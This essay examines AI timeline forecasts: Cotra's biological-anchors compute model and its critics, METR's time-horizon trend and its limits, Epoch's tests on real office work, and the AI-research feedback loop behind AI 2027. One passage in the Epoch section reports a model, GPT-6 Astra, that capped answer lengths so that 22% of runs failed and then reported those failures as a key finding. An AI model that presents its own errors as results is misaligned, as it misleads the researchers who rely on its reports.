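| Chinchilla scores 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects (2022) | Text prediction alone |
| Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam | Prediction, later training and tools |
| GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% or 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | Prediction, later training and software connecting the model to the games |
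| Claude and Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis | Prediction, later training, a mathematician's guidance and a proof checker |

Forecasters can't tell from the scores how much each ingredient contributed, so they can't tell what more text and larger models would have achieved without the rest. The scaling law covers only that first ingredient. Anyone who extends it to date human-level AI must also assume that later training will keep improving, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

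LeCun's argument remains strongest for physical work. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a conference in summer 2026 he granted that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless" for signals such as industrial sensor data. How much this weakness delays human-level AI depends on the definition. HLMI includes physical work, so it requires capable robots. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI excludes it, so a system could qualify without being able to do tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

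## Cotra's estimate from brains, evolution and training compute

The scaling law links compute to loss, but nobody knows what loss human-level AI requires. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used brains and evolution as guides to try to estimate directly how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, and when someone would be able to afford it. Her report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, gave a median date of about 2050.

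Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra pictured this as economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. TAI is defined by its effects, so AI could qualify without matching people at everything.

### Six guesses at the cost of training

Cotra called her reference points biological anchors. Each gives the total floating-point operations (FLOP) for one training run, assuming 2020 algorithms.

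The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If a brain performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and a person takes about $10^9$ seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the total is

$$10^{15} \times 10^9 = 10^{24}$$

Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, mainly because AI learns much less efficiently than a child. OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned from about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, from about 10,000 lifetimes of play. She then took into account that nobody had yet built a transformative AI. AlphaStar had used about $10^{23}$ FLOP at a cost of around \$1 million, and if slightly more compute had been enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it. Ruling out the smallest amounts of compute raised the median to $10^{28}$ FLOP.

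The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, roughly $10^{16}$ seconds ago. Cotra assumed the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10,000 FLOP per second. With $10^{21}$ animals alive at a time, that makes $10^{25}$ FLOP per second and $10^{41}$ FLOP in total.

Three more anchors start from a neural network about the size of a brain. Cotra supposed that it would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Its training would cost

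$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times D$$

$F$ is the amount of computation the network does in the time a person would experience as one second. She set it at $10^{16}$ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. $D$ is the number of examples the network needs. She estimated it from how that number grows with size in existing networks, and her results imply a $D$ of very roughly $10^{14}$.

$H$ is the effective horizon length, the average number of those seconds the network must run to get useful feedback from one example. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns how to acquire new skills over several months might have to practise that long before anyone could score the attempt. Effective horizon length differs from the time horizon, which measures the tasks a finished AI can complete.

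Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible for $H$, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore used three ranges, with medians of about 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. For the middle one, the calculation is roughly

$$10^{16} \times (3.2 \times 10^4) \times 10^{14} \approx 3 \times 10^{34}$$

The genome anchor uses even longer horizons, averaging about five years, but assumes far fewer parameters, about one for each of the 750 million bytes of information in the human genome. A model with fewer parameters needs fewer examples, so the total comes to $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP.

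Cotra doubted this anchor because a mouse's genome is about as large as a person's. By the anchor's reasoning, a network with a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power could be trained for about \$2.25 million to pick up new video games as well as a person does. Researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn new games within minutes.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
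| Human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | None given | 10% |

The medians cover 13 orders of magnitude, largely because of two unknowns. One is how long a network must wait for feedback, and a wait of a year is about a million times longer than one of 32 seconds. The other is how much of evolution has to be repeated. A child starts with whatever evolution built into the brain and learns for $10^9$ seconds. Evolution ran about $10^7$ times longer, with about $10^{10}$ times as much computing at any moment. Before any adjustment, evolution therefore used about $10^{17}$ times as much computation as a lifetime of learning.

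The weights are Cotra's judgements, and she expected other people's to differ. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she thought developers could probably find ways to avoid year-long training episodes, such as splitting up tasks or having people score the early steps. She also thought it quite possible that learning to predict what happens next would take most of the training compute, and that skills for longer tasks would then need little more. That would favour the short horizon. The success of language models since then has made this possibility more plausible, because they learn first from very short-horizon prediction and, after further training, can do tasks that take people hours.

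### From an amount of compute to a year

The effective compute that a developer can afford in year $t$ is

$$C(t) = S(t) \times Q(t) \times A(t)$$

where $S$ is spending on one training run, $Q$ is the number of FLOP a dollar buys and $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms compared with 2020. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a given amount of computing goes twice as far.

According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra assumed a \$1 billion training run in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it approached a limit of 1% of GDP. Cotra also assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

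Take the medium-horizon anchor and a halving time of three years for algorithms. Cotra expected a dollar to buy about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP in 2025, by which time algorithms would be about 3.2 times as efficient as in 2020. Effective compute in 2025 is then

$$10^9 \times (4 \times 10^{17}) \times 3.2 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{27}$$

Getting from there to $3 \times 10^{34}$ takes 24.5 doublings. Higher spending adds 0.5 doublings a year, cheaper computing 0.4 and better algorithms 0.33, for a total of 1.23. At that rate, it would take just under 20 years. But spending would reach its limit of 1% of GDP in 2042, assuming that limit is \$240 billion in 2025 and grows 3% a year. Spending growth would then slow, moving the date to 2046.

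The same calculation gives 2027 for the lifetime anchor, 2035 for the short horizon, 2042 for the genome, 2061 for the long horizon and 2074 for evolution. Because growth is exponential, estimates that span 13 orders of magnitude give dates within 47 years of each other.

Errors in the growth rates can matter just as much. The table shows when the medium-horizon anchor becomes affordable if one rate at a time is changed from 2025 onwards, compared with 2046 originally. The slower rates for spending and hardware come from superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) in a 2022 tournament that Hadshar analysed. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. The later estimates come from Genewein and colleagues.

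| Rate changed | Superforecasters' rate | Date | Later estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Doubles every 8.4 years | 2053 | 2.5 times a year | 2046 |
| Computing per dollar | Doubles every 4.1 years | 2051 | 1.5 times a year | 2042 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 1.6 years | 2041 | 3 times a year | 2034 |

Changing the assumption about algorithms moves the date most, by 12 years. Slower spending delays it by seven years, but faster spending makes no difference, because spending reaches the limit before 2046 either way. Combining all three later estimates gives a date of 2032.

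Cotra's full model used wide probability distributions for the compute required. Hadshar reports that it gave an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's conservative settings gave a median of 2090 and her aggressive settings gave 2040.

The superforecasters' inputs also produced a median of about 2090. Hadshar found that the slow growth in spending they forecast accounted for more of the difference from Cotra than any other input. They had expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost \$35 million, but costs had passed that figure by 2023.

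The superforecasters thought even the 2090 date was too early. With their inputs, the model gave about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but when the tournament's organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They evidently rejected the anchors, the link between compute and TAI, or both.

### How the growth rates turned out

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for TAI from 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She also raised her estimate of the computation a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, to $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. Hadshar gives three reasons for this increase: a newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one Cotra had used, large companies paid a half to a third of the prices she had assumed, and developers were using more of each chip's capacity. But Cotra became less confident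 that anyone would spend \$1 billion on a training run by 2025.

These two errors partly cancelled out. Cotra's original inputs implied that the largest training run in 2025 would use about $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. GPT-3 took about $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, and at the fourfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues report, the largest run would reach $10^{26}$ five years later. Her estimate of training compute was therefore within a factor of four.

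Cotra's forecast for algorithms was much less accurate. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) compares her assumptions with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch found that effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, with the amount of computing growing by a factor of 3.6 and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor of 3.0. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year.

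Alexander puts Cotra's assumed growth in effective compute at 3.6 times a year. The rates in the worked example multiply to about 2.35 times a year, probably because they start in 2025. Cotra expected spending to grow much faster before then, from AlphaStar's \$1 million to \$1 billion.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a considerably longer halving time, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a goal nobody can measure yet.

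In the worked example, a halving time of 16 months would have given 2039 instead of 2046. The adjustment therefore added about seven years, and the other five years of the gap to 2034 arise because 16 months was itself too long. Alexander blames the choice of task, since algorithms improve more slowly on easy problems, where researchers have already made most of the gains. But Genewein and colleagues put progress at about threefold a year for image recognition too. Relying on only six models may have been as much of a problem as the task.

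Estimates of algorithmic progress still vary widely. Genewein and colleagues cite figures of up to sixfold a year, which would bring the example's date forward from 2034 to 2032. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* proposes a far higher rate for matching an ability that an earlier model had. Matching an existing ability is easier than extending the frontier, so this rate can't simply replace the one in Cotra's model.

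The comparison has also become less clear. Cotra's formula counts only the computing used in training, but according to a discussion of that estimate, reasoning models can use more computing when they answer and so need less in training.

If effective compute has grown tenfold a year since GPT-3's $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, the largest training runs of late 2026 are equivalent to between $10^{29}$ and $10^{30}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At this pace, the largest runs passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025 without transforming the economy, which counts somewhat against that anchor. If growth continues at the same pace, they would reach the short-horizon median in 2028, the medium-horizon median in 2031, the long-horizon median in 2035 and the evolution anchor's median in 2038.

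The later dates in that series are too early unless something replaces the growth in spending. If spending started at \$1 billion in 2025 and grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would reach Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP in 2031. Progress would then slow to a factor of about 4.5 a year.

Other compute-based forecasts have also moved earlier. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added feedback from AI that helps with research, gave a median of 2043. Alexander reports that it gives 2030 with Epoch's growth rates. Sarma and colleagues found that the central estimates of compute-based models and prediction markets now fall in the 2030s. In February 2026, Alexander thought Cotra's own date was probably already earlier than 2040.

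### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in his 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that evolution produced the human brain through random mutation and selection, while researchers can understand a problem and use what they learn, so the amount of computing one process used is very weak evidence of how much the other needs. By the same reasoning, the fact that a brain runs on about 20 watts was no reason to predict human-level AI for the year when people could supply a computer with 20 watts.

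He also expected progress to come from new paradigms, which would change the compute requirement suddenly instead of halving it every few years. Since people were working hard to find such methods, he thought AI would arrive before Cotra's date. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, found both arguments fairly persuasive, and thought it crazy to estimate the work of AI scientists from natural selection among nematodes.

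One reply is that the model already includes algorithmic progress. Readers can enter a higher rate if they expect faster progress, or replace the anchors if they distrust them. A reviewer of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) thought this flexibility was the framework's main strength. For example, someone who believes that data is the bottleneck can raise the compute requirement and let it fall at whatever rate data collection improves. This is a fair defence of the equation, but it doesn't support the numbers Cotra put into it.

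A better reply is that the anchors that require the most computation serve mainly as upper limits. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that evolution's total computation, or less, would be enough, but she never argued that researchers would have to imitate evolution. She supported her estimate by pointing out that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than evolution used in a second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons.

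That comparison supports using evolution's total compute as an upper limit, but it also supports Yudkowsky's objection, because it shows that the total is a poor guide to what a designed system needs. A median date requires more than an upper limit, and Cotra's depends heavily on the medium-horizon anchor. In that anchor, biology supplies only the size of the network, while the number of examples comes from trends in machine learning and the horizon is a guess. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest against the evolution and lifetime anchors, which together have only 15% of the weight.

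So far, Cotra seems to have been more accurate about how AI progresses, and Yudkowsky about how soon it will arrive. Alexander thinks that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky expected had occurred by early 2026. The largest change was that models began to use more computing to reason before answering, which he considers too small to have invalidated Cotra's model. But he thinks Yudkowsky was basically right that AI would come before the 2050s, whether deep learning succeeded quickly or something replaced it.

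Alexander also found that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same date as using all six. The main error was in the estimate of how fast researchers' knowledge would reduce the compute requirement. This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint, although the knowledge came through steady improvements to existing methods.

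The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, since her forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, considered 2025–2040 the most likely period for TAI. He objected that Cotra's single values for the growth rates made the model overconfident. She had spread the compute requirement over many orders of magnitude but gave each anchor one fixed rate of algorithmic progress. As a result, the model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

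## METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

Cotra started from what developers put into AI, whereas METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures what the models can do. Its researchers estimate each model's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, and plot how this grows from one model to the next. Task length is measured in a skilled person's time, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take that person two hours. Models usually finish them sooner.

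### Timing people and models

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They assembled 170 tasks from three sets, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

| Set | Tasks | Time a person needs | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four files |
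| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Open-ended machine-learning engineering |

People made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR staff did the SWAA tasks, and outside professionals with about five years' experience on average did the longer ones. On HCAST, the professionals earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. They set every RE-Bench task at eight hours, and a model counted as succeeding if it matched the average score people reached in about that time.

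Thirteen models released between 2019 and 2025 then attempted the tasks, about eight times each, and programs scored the results. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task and $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Setting $p = 0.8$ gives the 80% horizon, $h/4^{1/\beta}$.

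Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The ratio of the two implies a $\beta$ of about 1, which simplifies the curve to $p = h/(h+t)$. On this curve, the model should complete 86% of ten-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour ones. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 36 seconds or less.

A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

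### The seven-month doubling time

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against the models' release dates and found that the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

METR trusted the growth rate more than any single time horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to suit AI raises every model's score together. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, AI would reach a given length only 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years.

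The models improved partly because they got better at recovering from mistakes. The researchers examined 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only two. This is direct evidence against LeCun's argument about compounding errors, which assumes that a model can't correct itself. But o1 abandoned the task too early in half of its failures, though it was failing on harder tasks than GPT-4 was.

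### Faster growth since 2024

Models released in 2024 suggested a much shorter doubling time, but there were too few of them to be sure. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling times in days.

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
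| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The change doesn't show in the first row because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other two rows, changing the tasks and the testing software shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The trend line became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

The estimated doubling time also depends on the period measured. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was possible if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but progress was slower. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending.

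The same proportional increase in task length may not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for models between about two and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so some of the growth after that was in the easier range. But the horizon then grew on the harder part of the scale too, from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, which is a doubling about every 113 days.

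### The best models outgrow the tasks

By early 2026 the leading models could do most of the tasks in METR's suite, so it became hard to find the task length at which they failed half the time. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that suite.

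Most of the long tasks' durations were also estimates. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The results also became more sensitive to how METR analysed the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less.

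Some people tried to get around this by converting scores on other benchmarks into time horizons. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined measure of many benchmarks, and concluded that Mythos Preview was 2.86 doublings ahead of Opus 4.6. This gave a horizon of 87 hours, well above METR's interval, and suggested the doubling time had shrunk from three months to one. The essay explored what would happen if monthly doubling continued, but warned against putting much confidence in so little data.

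In November 2026, METR published a new suite that added much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. Most of the new suite's figures for how long tasks take people are estimates. The scenario of monthly doubling from 87 hours was far too fast, since it would have the horizon passing a working month by May.

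Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, or one working week. By March she thought this was much too conservative.

### From 16 hours to a working month

Kwa and colleagues used a working month, or 167 hours, as a milestone. Starting from 16 hours, it takes

$$\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$$

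doublings. At 105 days each, close to the recent pace, that is about 12 months, and at the original 212 days it is about 24. Counting from March 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in March 2027 or March 2028.

The doubling time could also keep shrinking. If the first doubling takes $T$ and each one takes a fraction $r$ of the time before, then $n$ doublings take

$$T\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

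With $r$ below 1, this total never exceeds $T/(1-r)$, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The table starts from 16 hours and uses 2,000 hours for a working year.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days throughout | 24 months | 49 months | Never |
| 105 days throughout | 12 months | 24 months | Never |
| 105 days, then each 10% shorter | 10 months | 18 months | 35 months |
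| 105 days, then each 20% shorter | 9 months | 14 months | 17 months |

If the trend accelerates, AI would reach a horizon of one working month only two or three months sooner, but it would reach longer horizons much sooner. An infinite horizon would mean that task length no longer limits the model, at least on tasks like METR's. In the data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. METR also sees no sign of the slowdown that an S-curve would require. Until growth slows, an S-curve fitted to the data could have almost any ceiling.

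In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to reach a working month between late 2028 and early 2031. From 40 hours in November 2026, that would take 2.1 more doublings. The horizon would reach a working month in mid-2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if it doubled every seven months, the original rate. Both dates are earlier than the range they gave.

These dates are for a 50% success rate. In the original study, the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long, so reaching the same task length at 80% would take another 2.3 doublings, or eight months at the 105-day pace. Under the simplified curve, the 99% horizon is 1/99 as long as the 50% one and would reach a working month almost two years later. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

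### New workers and untidy work

The people METR timed had little background knowledge of the tasks, and METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real tasks from work on METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the software's maintainers. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. A model with a 16-hour horizon may therefore replace only one to three hours of work by someone who knows the project well.

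Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as being unfamiliar, using up a limited resource or requiring coordination in real time. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, even for tasks of the same length. But success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the less messy and the messier groups, so within this range the models improved as quickly on messier work.

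A software horizon doesn't carry over directly to other fields either. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons starting at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A one-month horizon in software engineering would therefore not show that an AI is human-level under any of the broad definitions.

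### Work that a program can't score

The original study scored all its tasks automatically, which misses some faults. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. They objected to the code's quality and to breaches of the project's conventions.

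In November 2026 METR added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design AI evaluations for METR to use, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, and Faisal writes that every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. METR has too few of these tasks to calculate a trend. Matt Putz, one of its researchers, called such work "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

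Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders used a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They warn that this doesn't mean the work is 65% automated, because models may be meeting the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced none, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

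*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second round of the test in November. None of the six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the office expects of its employees. However, Hong and colleagues had already removed one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. One reason to expect a gap is that reinforcement learning depends on scoring many attempts, and it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. METR's and Epoch's results are good evidence of a gap, but it is less clear whether the gap is growing, because both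 groups have tested open-ended work for only a short time.

### A constant gap or a growing one

Forecasters can allow for a constant gap between METR's tasks and real work, because it delays every milestone by the same amount. Many of them therefore care more about the trend's slope than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those task times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but at 105 days per doubling, that is only about four months of progress. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong.

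A growing gap would be more serious, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data show one. Naam used OpenAI and Google figures on how their staff use AI. Faisal reports that the horizon on this work at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. At the latest doubling time, a constant 33-fold gap would mean that AI reached a given horizon on this work about 18 months later than the chart implies. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

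His comparison has weaknesses. The long horizons are converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR, and the main data cover four months at one company. Naam discusses another objection, that some of the tasks staff give to AI may be impossible. If 15% are, a model must complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Under the simplified curve, this makes its 80% horizon a quarter as long with no change in its ability. Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, but a fixed share of them wouldn't make the gap grow.

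In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to the word "exponential", arguing that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. A model whose horizon doubles isn't necessarily twice as capable, and the same progress is a straight line on a scale that counts doublings. This is a good reason not to infer an explosion in capability from the shape of METR's chart. It matters less for predicting when AI will complete month-long software tasks, since that date is the same on either scale.

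Cotra defends METR's tasks as some of the hardest and best available, but agrees that the latest horizons are too noisy to take literally. The AI Futures Project, which has used time horizons in its own forecasts, has called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. This compares the measure with other benchmarks, most of which have a maximum score that models soon reach.

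METR's measure has a practical limit because someone has to build and time the tasks. A commenter in the forum discussion *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* expects this to get exponentially harder as the tasks get longer. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours also depends on other people and projects, so it is hard to turn into a separate task. The commenter concludes that the original measure will eventually not be worth maintaining, partly because AI's effects depend more on how much it speeds people up than on the length of tasks it can complete.

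## AI 2027 and forecasts in which AI speeds up its own research

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. If each model speeds up research more than the one before, progress can accelerate even when spending and staff grow no faster than usual. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast based on this idea. The group moved its forecast dates later at the end of 2025, then earlier three times in 2026.

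### The research loop

Researchers at an AI company spend much of their time looking for better algorithms. They come up with an idea, write code to test it, run an experiment on the company's chips and use the result to decide what to try next. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, AI takes over this work in stages.

Coding comes first because a computer can check much of it automatically, which suits it to reinforcement learning. Automating coding has a limited effect by itself. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every experiment needs the same mix of coding and thought, an AI that did all the coding instantly would only double the number of experiments the researcher could complete.

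AI then has to learn to choose promising experiments and understand their results, a skill the forecasters call research taste. If an average researcher finds a useful improvement in one experiment out of 20 and the best researchers find one in five, better judgement alone could quadruple the number of useful improvements a company finds with the same chips. The forecasters use the term Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) for, roughly, an AI that codes and chooses experiments better than a team of the best people.

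The company uses the improved algorithms to build a new model, which may be more capable or need less compute to run. If it needs less compute, the company can run more copies on the same chips, and the copies look for further improvements. Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, which begins only after someone has built an ultraintelligent machine, this loop starts when AI can do only part of the research, so it can also bring forward human-level AI.

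### Davidson's condition

Faster research doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 forecast added this feedback to Cotra's model, asks how many times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. This number is $r$. Software is twice as good if it lets the same chips do twice as much AI work.

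Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If $Q$ is the quality of the software and $E$ is the total effort so far, then

$$Q = E^r, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = kQ$$

where $k$ is a constant. Solving these equations shows that each doubling of quality takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If $r$ is below 1, they get longer. In the table, the first doubling takes six months in both cases.

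| | $r = 1.5$ | $r = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling takes | 4.8 months | 7.6 months |
| Fifth doubling takes | 2.4 months | 15 months |
| Software is 32 times better after | 20 months | 50 months |
| Software is 1,000 times better after | 26 months | 17 years |

With $r = 1.5$, software quality would in theory become infinite after 29 months. The condition for such growth is equivalent to an exponent above 1 in the general feedback equation when AI supplies all the research labour. Estimates of $r$ from the economic data were about 5 for chip density and 0.3 for the productivity of the whole US economy.

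It is hard to say where AI software falls between those figures. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or about 1.6 doublings. If the total research effort behind them doubles each year, $r$ is 1.6. If the effort triples, $r$ is 1. A forecaster would need good figures for both growth rates to know which side of the threshold AI is on, and companies publish little about how much research they do.

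### Computing power for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A model by Ryan Greenblatt, which several other forecasters use, makes the speed of software progress proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. If AI makes every researcher ten times faster but the company has no more chips for experiments, software progress speeds up only 3.5-fold.

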